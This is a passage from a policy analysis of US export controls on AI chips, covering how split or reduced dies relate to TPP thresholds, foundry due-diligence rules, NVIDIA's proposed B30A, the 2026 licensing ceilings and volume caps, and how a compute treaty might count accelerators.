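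Passing off the pieces of a split accelerator as gaming chips would be harder. According to CSET, officials and lawyers would look at public marketing material and features meant for data centres, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection. Small pieces need that kind of connection to work well together. A maker could leave it out to qualify for the exemption, but the pieces would then have to communicate over slower links. The exemption is therefore more useful to people who buy ordinary gaming cards in bulk than to a company trying to divide an H100.

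### What industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents most of the US chip industry, argued that the density limit was too strict for smaller chips. It wanted BIS to let data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 use the notification procedure even at a density of 5.92 or more, and saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to exclude them. It pointed out that BIS already treated chips below 4,800 as less powerful, since it exempted those not meant for data centres.

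This argument leaves out BIS's stated reason for the density test. A quarter of an H100 is much less powerful than a whole one, but BIS was worried that customers would buy four. The comparison with gaming chips is also weak, because BIS exempted them partly on the grounds that they are harder to use in large systems.

Under the Association's proposal, exporters would still have had to notify BIS when selling the quarters to China, and BIS could have refused large orders. This might be a reasonable way to deal with splitting, because the danger comes from the number of chips and a notification includes the quantity. It would work only if BIS could recognise when several exporters were supplying the same customer. BIS says its approval covers only the exporter who applied, so different exporters may file separate notifications for the same product.

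The Association also complained that the notification procedure was in practice a new licence requirement, and that exporters often couldn't predict quantities because customers usually order a few samples before deciding how many chips to buy. The Association asked whether an exporter should estimate shipments over six months or two years. The period matters for split chips because shipments that look harmless over six months could add up to enough chips for a large cluster over two years.

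For the exemption, the Association proposed defining a data centre as a facility that provides "shared access to applications and data" through complex computing, network and storage equipment. It wanted to distinguish facilities where companies train models from equipment that runs finished models elsewhere. A definition would give exporters more certainty, but this one might leave out a large cluster that one company uses only for itself. The Association also suggested technical limits like those BIS uses to define a supercomputer. These would avoid that problem.

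It went further and proposed exempting chips that anyone can buy from a shop's stock and install without much help, on the grounds that export controls can't work for products sold this way. That may be true, but the exemption would give makers of small accelerators an incentive to sell them through shops, where a buyer could collect as many as it needed.

The Association objected more broadly that controls on less powerful products help foreign competitors. If US companies can't sell such chips in China, Chinese suppliers gain a larger market and more reason to invest in their own designs. In its 2023 rule, BIS accepted that restrictions might give Chinese companies an opportunity and said it would monitor this and adjust the controls where necessary. This objection would be stronger against a lower TPP floor, since the products just below 1,600 are the easiest for Chinese companies to replace.

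## Can regulators catch the dies before they are packaged together?

Regulators can catch the dies if the foundry knows what the finished package will contain, but it often doesn't. The foundry makes dies from a customer's layout file, and another company may cut the wafers and package the dies. In 2023, US regulators issued rules on which orders foundries should treat as suspicious. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that advanced logic chips are controlled unless a trusted company vouches for the design or the final package.

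### What a foundry can see

The quarter-size H100 die from the earlier examples has a TPP of 3,958, and a package with two of them has a TPP of 7,916. Regulators can't tell from the layout of one die how many will share a package. A high-speed interface along one edge suggests that the die will be paired with another, but Biren used the same die in both a one-die product and a two-die product.

Foundries can't easily check even the TPP of a single die. According to CSET, they lack the technology to screen design files for TPP or performance density, so they rely mostly on what customers tell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says contracts can also forbid a foundry from analysing confidential design files.

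A foundry knows which process it is using and how large the die is, so it can estimate the number of transistors. BIS therefore based its foundry checks on transistor counts, which are only a rough substitute for performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 TPP per billion transistors. The table applies that ratio to the thresholds in US rules.

| Transistors | TPP at the H100's ratio | Significance |
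|---|---|---|
| 8.1 billion | 1,600 | Lowest TPP that 3A090 covers |
| 24 billion | 4,800 | Main TPP limit |
| 30 billion | 5,940 | Transistor limit in the 2025 foundry rule |
| 50 billion | 9,900 | 2023 warning sign |

Other designs have different ratios. A chip with large caches has fewer operations per transistor, for example, and an older design usually does too.

### The 2023 warning sign

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The foundry then had to investigate the customer, the use and the destination, whatever the customer said about performance. If it couldn't resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

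The warning covered computers and electronic assemblies as well as integrated circuits, so a foundry couldn't ignore it just because each die was small. Two dies of 30 billion transistors each, joined in a package with HBM, would have triggered it, but only if the foundry knew that the customer planned to join them.

CSET thought the warning had probably made evasion significantly harder for Chinese designers. Foundries had good reason to be careful, since a company is liable if it knows a violation is likely, and one employee's knowledge legally counts as the whole company's.

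By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that its guidance hadn't fully worked. One problem was that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 50 billion transistors would reach twice the main TPP limit.

BIS also described how a customer could exploit the gap between the foundry and the packaging firm. The customer orders a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, then hires a separate company to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limits. The foundry sees an order that doesn't trigger the warning, and the packaging firm has no design file to check. BIS presented this as hypothetical and didn't name anyone who had done it, but said it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

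### The January 2025 presumption

The 2025 rule changed what a foundry has to assume. It applies to logic chips made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging firm that exports such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, and is meant for data centres. It then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

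- An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the final package is below the transistor limit.
- An approved packaging firm packages the die and makes the same attestation.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The original list had 33, including NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorised designers are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in an embargoed country, and have agreed to supply information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire on whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether anyone in the transaction is on a US restricted list.

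For everyone else, the outcome depends on the transistor count of the final package. The limit varies with the year of export and whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher figure given |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

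HBM has therefore made no difference to the limit so far. The missing figure for 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. BIS presumably meant the limit of 35 billion to last until the end of that year, but a cautious foundry would use 30 billion.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the foundry rule as expanding the controls from chips with 50 billion transistors and HBM to chips with around 30 to 40 billion. This is a little misleading, because the rule didn't change the performance limits in 3A090, and an approved designer can clear a chip with any number of transistors by attesting to its performance.

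The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two methods for counting a die's transistors. The quick one multiplies the die's area by the largest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. For a 250-square-millimetre die and a process that can fit 130 million, the estimate is 32.5 billion, which is too high to pass. But real designs rarely reach that maximum density, so the foundry can then use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file. If it finds 25 billion, the die passes.

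The quick method can only overestimate, so a die that passes is safe. It also needs no confidential information, so restrictive contracts don't prevent its use.

Another, more confusing drafting mistake is in the version of the rule published in February 2025. Under one paragraph, companies must presume that a chip is controlled if its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is the opposite of what BIS explained a month earlier, and it contradicts the three exemptions just above it. Foundries can work out what BIS meant, but the rule was supposed to provide simple, objective tests.

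### Why the packaging firm matters

The packaging firm is the first company to physically handle all the dies that go into one product, so it can count them instead of relying on the customer's description. BIS initially approved 24 companies for this role, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China can't join the list, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

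Suppose a designer that is neither approved nor authorised orders dies for export in 2026, each with 20 billion transistors. That is a quarter of the H100's count, so each die could be the quarter-size H100.

| Final product | Transistors in the package | Approved packaging firm | Unapproved packaging firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die per package | 20 billion | Can attest; no presumption | Presumed controlled |
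| Two dies in one package | 40 billion | Can't attest; presumed controlled | Presumed controlled |

Under the 2023 guidance, neither product would have triggered the warning, even with HBM, because 40 billion transistors is below the 50 billion threshold. Yet the two-die package is well over the TPP limit. The 2025 rule catches it, and would still do so in later years even if the package had no HBM, because the count would have to be below 40 billion to escape the rule.

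If the packaging firm is unapproved, the foundry must treat even a single 20-billion-transistor die as controlled, however the customer plans to use it. This closes the route that BIS described, because the customer can no longer send small dies to an unknown company for assembly unless someone applies for a licence. A foundry that packages the dies in its own plant, outside the embargoed countries, can attest to the packaged chip as an approved packaging firm would.

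The foundry's check wouldn't reveal that a designer was illegally sending the product with one die per package to China without a licence. That die is a quarter of an H100 and has only 20 billion transistors, so an approved packaging firm can attest that the product is below the transistor limit. But the product still needs a licence under the 2023 density test.

At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a single die with slightly fewer than 30 billion transistors could even have a TPP above 4,800. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below its transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the chips on sale in 2025, but the limit leaves designers a margin of several billion transistors. The pieces of an H100 split ten ways would be even further below the limit, with about 8 billion transistors each.

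The check also ends when the package is finished, so it doesn't cover packages that a buyer later connects on boards, or dies that someone removes from their packages and rejoins, as SemiAnalysis feared would happen with Biren's parts.

BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year. It designed the exemptions so that most of the foundries' business, which comes from designers in the United States, Taiwan and allied countries, could continue without licences.

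### Reduced designs sent to TSMC

Some Chinese companies have tried to keep their access to TSMC by submitting less powerful chip designs. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that Biren and Alibaba were doing this, and Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had done the same in late 2023, after BIS tightened the performance limits.

As with Biren's missing link, this is compliance if the finished chip really is weaker. The foundry can see if the designer has removed computing blocks, because the die is smaller. But lowering the clock speed, or planning to switch off a block after manufacture, leaves the layout mostly unchanged, so the foundry has to trust the customer.

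Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese designer gains much less from reducing a chip's performance without changing its layout. NVIDIA, as an approved designer, can attest that the H20, its slowed-down H100, is outside 3A090. A Chinese company with an identical chip would have to rely on the transistor count, and the chip's 80 billion transistors are far above the 30 billion threshold. To get below it, the company would have to leave circuits out of the die, producing a small chip that it couldn't later restore to full performance.

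### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The largest known failure of foundry checks did not involve splitting. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which they describe as a violation of export controls. In October 2024, the press reported that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed the orders. Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei.

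The 2.9 million figure comes from analysts at SemiAnalysis and isn't an official count. The dies fit both the Ascend 910B, which uses one, and the 910C, which uses two, so they would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 accelerators, including 653,000 910Cs. At that rate, the TSMC dies could have covered roughly two years of production. In September 2025, they expected the stock to run out within nine months.

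Huawei was able to place these orders because TSMC didn't know, or didn't establish, who would receive the dies. Huawei didn't need to divide its accelerator to place them, and dividing it wouldn't have helped. Each die, at about 6,060 TPP, was over the limit by itself. Huawei was also on the Entity List, so TSMC would have needed a US licence to supply it with even much weaker chips.

The case shows that a per-die limit achieves little if the foundry can't measure the quantity it limits. A correct TPP calculation for one die would have been enough to stop the order, without any information about the package or Huawei.

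The 2025 rule would probably have stopped it too. At the H100's ratio of transistors to TPP, a die with a TPP of 6,060 would have about 31 billion transistors, and an older design like the Ascend probably needs more. No packaging firm could have honestly attested that the die had fewer than 30 billion, and a Chinese intermediary couldn't have become an approved or authorised designer.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets other products from TSMC through shell companies, including 5-nanometre data-centre processors and switches for its clusters, and they consider the existing checks on customers insufficient. If they are right, counting transistors won't solve the problem, because an ordinary processor or switch can meet the transistor limit without any misreporting and still be illegal to supply to Huawei.

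They also report that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips packaged with HBM, though they think this has stopped. The buyers apparently wanted the memory. A transistor limit does not stop this, because a dummy die can have so few transistors that the package easily passes. BIS has controlled HBM separately since December 2024.

Controlling HBM may be a better way to stop large accelerators than controlling logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected Huawei to run short of memory before dies. A regulator who misses the dies can still limit the number of finished accelerators by restricting the memory packaged with them.

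### From counting transistors to vetting designers

The November 2026 rule that limited remote access to data centres also changed the foundry checks. According to the National Law Review, the two routes based on the final package no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of the other country groups that BIS restricts, or one of five newly added countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also says that the change depends on where the designer is located or where its parent is headquartered.

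In the South Korean Electronic Times report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) says the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 expects it to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to process such orders quickly.

If the designer is in China, the dies in the two-die example are now presumed to be controlled in every case, even when a single 20-billion-transistor die is packaged alone by an approved company. The designer can't avoid this by becoming approved or authorised, because companies headquartered in China aren't eligible. On this reading, the presumption even covers a phone processor that a foundry makes for a Chinese company on an advanced process, although phone chips have little to do with AI training. BIS can still grant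 a licence.

This largely settles the problem of hidden packaging for openly Chinese customers. Regulators no longer try to separate harmless chips from dangerous ones, so the foundry doesn't need to know what these customers plan to do with the dies. The rule also affects designers elsewhere, because a foundry or packaging firm needs a licence to transfer a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

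The remaining loophole is for a company to pose as one from an allied country. An authorised designer can clear its own chip with a data sheet, and the foundry's questionnaire is the main check on who owns the designer. A shell company in Taiwan with a concealed Chinese owner would not legally qualify as an authorised designer, but the foundry might not discover the owner.

BIS planned to close this gap in April 2026 by requiring authorised designers to apply for approval, after which their status would last only 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that the extension let designers in allied countries keep their status without worrying about the 180-day limit. The extension also left foundries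 responsible for most of the vetting for another eight months.

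## Are two half-size chips worth one full-size chip?

For training large AI models, two half-size chips are worth nearly as much as one full-size chip if each costs about half as much and the buyer can connect them with fast links. The best test case is the B30A, which NVIDIA wanted to sell in China in 2025. It would reportedly have had one compute die, while NVIDIA's flagship Blackwell Ultra accelerator, the B300, has two. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about a fifth more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. They wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that favours strict controls on chip sales to China.

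### The chip NVIDIA proposed

The B30A's specifications come from press reports, which Adamson and colleagues used for their comparison.

| | B300 | B30A, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 1 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 4 |
| TPP | About 60,000 | About 30,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Price per card | About $53,000 | About $22,500 |

NVIDIA could easily make a chip like this. Adamson and colleagues point out that it needs no substantial change to the existing design, and that NVIDIA could shift production between the two products depending on demand and US government approval.

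Not every report described a half-size chip. Adamson and colleagues link to a Tom's Hardware article about a Chinese version called the B30, with 80% of the standard Blackwell's performance. One die can't do 80% of the work of two identical dies, so the B30 would presumably have kept both, with some computing blocks switched off. In August 2025, President Trump said he might allow a Blackwell with 30% to 50% taken off, a deeper cut than the B30's. Only the upper end of that range matches a single die.

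The B30A's TPP is more than six times the main threshold of 4,800, so the chip was not an attempt to get under a published limit, and NVIDIA would have needed a licence for every sale to China. Adamson and colleagues say it exceeds the limits "by more than 18 times" because they compare it with 1,600, the lower threshold for dense chips. The question was whether officials would treat half a chip as a meaningful concession.

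The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to export the B30A or any other version of the flagship Blackwell chips, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A year later, Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were still off limits to Chinese buyers, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

### What a cluster of halves would cost

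Adamson and colleagues compared a cluster of B30As with a cluster of B300s that had the same total peak performance and memory bandwidth. Both clusters use servers with eight accelerators, so two B30A servers replace each B300 server.

The first is the servers. Nobody had published prices for B300 or B30A servers, so Adamson and colleagues used price ratios from the previous generation. A server with eight H200s (the H100's successor, with more and faster memory) cost about 10 times as much as one H200 card. A server with eight H20s cost about 13 times as much as one H20 card, because the rest of the server costs much the same whichever card goes into it. Those ratios give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, so two B30A servers cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.

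They assumed that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, so they double. They also assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers draw about 0.8 times as much as one B300 server.

They then weighted these ratios with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had analysed 41 clusters used to train leading models. Servers made up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%:

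0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The energy figure is the least convincing part. It comes from a comparison of H20 and H200 servers, which draw 4.2 and 10.2 kilowatts. But the H20 draws less power because NVIDIA switched off most of its computing ability, whereas a B30A would run its one die at full speed. Two B30As would more likely use at least as much power as one B300, because some data that stays inside the B300's package would have to cross a board, and each server has its own fans and host processors. This hardly changes the result, since energy is a small share of the total.

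Card price and network cost matter more. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the weights the same.

| Assumption | Servers | Networking | Energy | Total cost relative to B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson and colleagues' estimate | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| B30A servers use 50% more energy in total | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| The B30A costs exactly half as much as a B300 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.38 |
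| Total network cost stays the same | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

The third row shows how much the result depends on the reported price of $22,500, which is only 42% of the B300's. The last row is an optimistic case in which each B30A gets a network link with half the speed at half the price. Adamson and colleagues instead double the network budget, which would probably give the B30A cluster more total bandwidth than the B300 cluster, so this assumption may make their figure too high.

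The halves are still worth buying in all of these versions. Even at 1.38, a buyer who can't get B300s would readily pay the difference, and Adamson and colleagues expected the Chinese government to cover it with subsidies.

Their estimate leaves out the performance lost to slower links between chips. They saw little reason for B30A clusters to reach a lower share of their peak performance than B300 clusters, because the two chips have the same ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth, and US companies already train models on very different chips. But the B300's dies exchange data over a 10 TB/s link, and two B30As would have to use NVLink or something slower. The earlier transformer example suggests a loss of several per cent for a small group of chips joined by NVLink, and a larger loss as the group grows.

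### Performance per dollar

Adamson and colleagues mainly argue that governments should look at how much computing power a buyer gets for a given sum, because companies train large models on clusters and can add more chips. A per-chip limit can still reduce how much computing power that sum buys, but only if weaker chips are worse value. The H20 and the B30A differ greatly in value for money.

| Card | TPP | Reported price | Cards needed to match one B300 | Cost of those cards |
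|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 60,000 | $53,000 | 1 | $53,000 |
| B30A | 30,000 | $22,500 | 2 | $45,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | $10,000 to $13,000 | 26 | $260,000 to $338,000 |

NVIDIA still had to pay for a full-size die and a full set of memory for each H20, so the price fell much less than the computing power. A customer would have to spend roughly five to six times as much on H20s as on B300s for the same peak performance. The B30A would have had half the silicon and half the memory, so its price could have fallen in proportion. Two B30A cards would have been cheaper than one B300, not counting servers and networking.

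The comparison favors the B300 and the B30A because their TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 can't do and which developers have so far used mainly to run models rather than train them. TPP also doesn't measure memory, which often matters more than computing power when a finished model is answering users. Adamson and colleagues themselves describe the H20 as excellent for that work.

IFP applied the same reasoning to the H200 in December 2025 and concluded that per-chip measures have "limited strategic relevance" where buyers can network the chips in similar configurations. At 8-bit precision, the H200 offers about 70% of the B300's computing power per dollar, and a training cluster of H200s would cost roughly 50% more than an equivalent B300 cluster. That increase is larger than for the B30A, which was newer and supposedly riskier to sell.

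The result changes if developers learn to train with 4-bit arithmetic. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then be only about 20% as cost-effective as a B300 cluster. A B30A would not lose value this way, because it has the same circuits as the B300. So a half-size version of the newest chip can stay cost-effective longer than a full-size older chip.

Performance per dollar is a better guide than performance per chip for a buyer who can order as many chips as it likes. It is less useful when chips are scarce. A company limited to 10,000 chips, or short of data centre space, would much rather have B300s than B30As, whatever the price.

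### Where two halves fall short

A company would need 16,000 B30As in 2,000 servers to match 8,000 B300s in 1,000 servers. It would also have to install and maintain twice as many boards, host processors and network connections.

More parts also mean more failures, which Adamson and colleagues don't include. The increase depends on which parts fail. If each package fails at the same rate regardless of its size, the B30A cluster has twice as many failures, and a training run that needs every accelerator stops twice as often. If most failures come from the dies and memory stacks, both clusters have about the same number of failures because they contain equal numbers of each, though the extra boards, cables and network cards would still add some.

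The limit on how many chips can share the fastest links is a harder problem. Adamson and colleagues expected NVIDIA to offer the B30A in systems of 72 as well as in servers of eight. A 72-chip system would have half the computing power and half the memory of the equivalent B300 system. A very large model that needs more would have to send traffic between systems over a network slower than NVLink. IFP accepts that larger, faster-linked groups help with some kinds of inference (running a finished model), but thinks most workloads don't need them.

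For most work, these disadvantages are moderate. They are much smaller than those of splitting a chip into ten pieces to get below the 2023 thresholds. A B30A is a large accelerator, with almost twice the TPP of an H100.

### The case for selling to China anyway

NVIDIA and US officials have defended sales to China mostly on commercial and strategic grounds. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

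The reasoning, which resembles the Semiconductor Industry Association's objection to the 2023 limits, is that NVIDIA's sales take customers and money away from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. On this view, it is an advantage that two B30As are nearly as good as one B300, because Chinese companies would have little reason to buy a domestic chip instead.

Adamson and colleagues replied that production, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. In B300 equivalents, five estimates of its 2025 output range from 1% to 4% of US output, so Huawei could sell everything it made whether or not NVIDIA sold in China. They also expected the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for domestic suppliers. American chips would then add to China's computing power without replacing many Chinese chips.

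They forecast that if the United States allowed no exports and nobody smuggled chips, US companies would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026. With B30A sales, the ratio would fall below 4, and in the most extreme case Chinese companies would obtain slightly more than US companies. These numbers depend far more on how many chips China buys than on the size of each one. Even in the cautious sales scenario, China accounts for 26% of NVIDIA's revenue.

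Later events give each side mixed support. The United States approved H200 sales in 2026, but China restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. This supports the prediction that Beijing would protect its own suppliers, and it makes the larger sales scenarios look doubtful. Adamson and colleagues expected US companies to produce the equivalent of 26.1 million H100s in 2026, and 600,000 H200s are about 2% of that. But a B30A would have been more attractive than an H200, so Beijing might have been more willing to let it in.

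### The 2025 limit on bandwidth

Before the debate over the B30A, the US government had tried a different kind of per-chip limit. The H20 was below the 2023 thresholds, which ignored memory. In April 2025, BIS told NVIDIA in an "is-informed letter" that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Such a letter imposes a requirement on a particular company without changing the published rules.

NVIDIA told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS didn't publish the letter, so NVIDIA's description is the best public account of the test.

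The B30A's reported memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is about the same as the H20's, so it would probably have met this condition as well as exceeding the TPP limit. But a bandwidth limit that applies to each package has the same weakness as a TPP limit. A package with half the memory stacks has half the memory bandwidth, so a maker can keep dividing until each piece is under the limit. Including interconnect bandwidth in the limit makes this less attractive, since small pieces need fast links to work well together.

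By August 2025, the US government had eased the H20 restriction and started to license limited exports. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chip. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200.

### The ceilings of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule's case-by-case licence review covers only chips below both of these ceilings:

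TPP < 21,000

total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s

The second ceiling covers all traffic between the chip and its DRAM, including HBM in the package and memory chips elsewhere on the board, so a maker can't lower the figure by moving memory out of the package. The one exception is memory that the chip reaches over a link already counted as interconnect bandwidth.

There is no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant has to report it. BIS defines it as the total for all the chip's connections, excluding bandwidth to other ICs on the same package, so the fast link between two dies doesn't count. Biren needed this reading for its two-die chip in 2022, when the rules didn't address the point.

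The next table applies the two ceilings to whole and divided versions of the B300.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No, over both |
| Half (the B30A) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No, over on TPP |
| Third | 20,000 | 2,667 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |

Half of the B300's TPP is too high, but a third is just low enough. The B300 has two dies, so NVIDIA can't split it into thirds, but it could use one die and switch off slightly more than 30% of its computing blocks. It could leave all four of that die's memory stacks connected, because their 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth is well below the limit.

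NVIDIA could get one die below 21,000 with even less loss to the buyer by permanently slowing its 4-bit mode by a third. At 8 bits, a B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 40,000, or 20,000 for each die. Each die scores 30,000 only because its 4-bit mode is extra fast, so slowing that mode would let a one-die chip pass with its 8-bit speed intact. As of December 2025, IFP had seen no evidence that any leading developer was using 4-bit arithmetic at scale for training, so the buyer would have lost little at the time.

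Before export, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the TPP and both kinds of bandwidth. This is a better check than the government had on Biren's missing link, though a test still can't easily show whether a customer could re-enable disabled blocks.

A third-size B300 might also be too new to qualify. In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. Taken at face value, this condition excludes any chip that NVIDIA designed afterwards to fit the ceilings. The paragraphs that set out the ceilings don't repeat the condition, however, so its legal force is a little unclear. Applicants also have to explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch.

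### Why the volume cap ignores the cut

The same rule requires the applicant to show that the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the first US sale to the date of the application.

Suppose US customers have bought 6 billion TPP of a product. The exporter can then send up to 3 billion to China. If each chip has a TPP of 60,000, that allows 50,000 chips. With half-size chips it allows 100,000, and with third-size chips 150,000. The number of packages changes but the amount of computing power doesn't, because cutting a chip in two leaves the sum of the TPPs the same. (A whole or half B300 wouldn't qualify under the ceilings, so those cases are only arithmetic.)

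A cap on the number of chips, by contrast, would discourage splitting. If the limit were 50,000 units, an exporter selling half-size chips could sell only half as much computing power, so it would want each chip to be as powerful as the per-chip ceilings allowed.

The cap is stricter for a newly divided chip than this example suggests, because it is 50% of US sales of the same product. US sales of whole B300s don't count toward the allowance for third-size chips. If NVIDIA made a third-size chip only for China, the chip would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero. NVIDIA would first have to find American customers for it, who would have little reason to choose it over the full-size version.

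Even without splitting, the cap doesn't set a maximum for China's computing power. It is a ratio, so the permitted total grows with US sales, and each eligible product has its own allowance.

### Where the policy stood in December 2026

The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access, issued in November 2026, lists no change to the January ceilings or the volume cap. Like the cap, the rule's new limit of 12 million TPP per data centre gives no advantage to divided chips, since it is equivalent to 200 B300s, 400 half-size chips or 600 third-size chips. Splitting a data centre across several sites may not avoid the limit either, because it covers linked data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS would add them together.

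NVIDIA stopped using the January policy at almost the same time. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang left the week before, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s or related products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

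The licensing route remained formally open, including for AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as a chip that qualifies. But besides a chip below the ceilings, a Chinese buyer in December 2026 needed a US licence, a seller willing to ship and permission from Beijing to import, none of which depends on how many dies are in the package.

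## What should a compute treaty count?

A treaty that limits AI hardware should count the total computing power of all accelerators that are linked together or share a site. Splitting a chip in two doubles the number of packages but leaves that total unchanged. However, nobody can count every phone and laptop in the world, so the treaty also needs an inclusion floor, a level below which items don't count. Pieces small enough to fall below the floor are left out of the total.

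No compute treaty exists, but researchers have proposed several. In the most detailed draft, each country declares its stock of AI chips and other countries check the declaration. An export limit per chip encourages sellers to make each piece small, but a cap on the number of chips would encourage countries to make each one as large as possible, so a good unit for counting compute should not reward either strategy.

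### Two counts of the same silicon

The table compares a country that owns 1,000 of NVIDIA's two-die B300 packages, each on its own board, with one that owns the same silicon as 2,000 single-die packages, like the B30A that NVIDIA proposed for China. It assumes 60,000 TPP per B300, about 800 square millimetres per die and NVIDIA's maximum of 1,400 watts per package.

| Unit | 1,000 two-die packages | 2,000 single-die packages |
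|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Packages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Boards | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Servers with eight packages | 125 | 250 |
| Racks with 72 linked packages | 14 | 28 |
| Clusters, if all are on one network | 1 | 1 |
| Total TPP | 60 million | 60 million |
| Logic die area | 1.6 million mm² | 1.6 million mm² |
| Electrical power | Up to 1.4 megawatts | Slightly more, for extra boards and links |

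Under a cap of 1,000 packages, the country would choose the B300s and then look for packages with even more dies. *RailX* (2025), a paper on networks for AI training, describes ways to put many chips into one package, including systems that cover a whole wafer.

### NVIDIA's changing count

An accelerator count can easily change even when the hardware doesn't, as NVIDIA has shown. NVIDIA sells its accelerators as GPUs (graphics processing units), and its Blackwell rack, the NVL72, is named after the 72 GPU packages inside. In March 2025, Jensen Huang announced that the company would count dies instead for the next generation, Rubin. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that he apologised on stage for the change. A Rubin rack with the same number of packages as the NVL72 was named the NVL144, and HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin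 AI Superchip* also uses that name.

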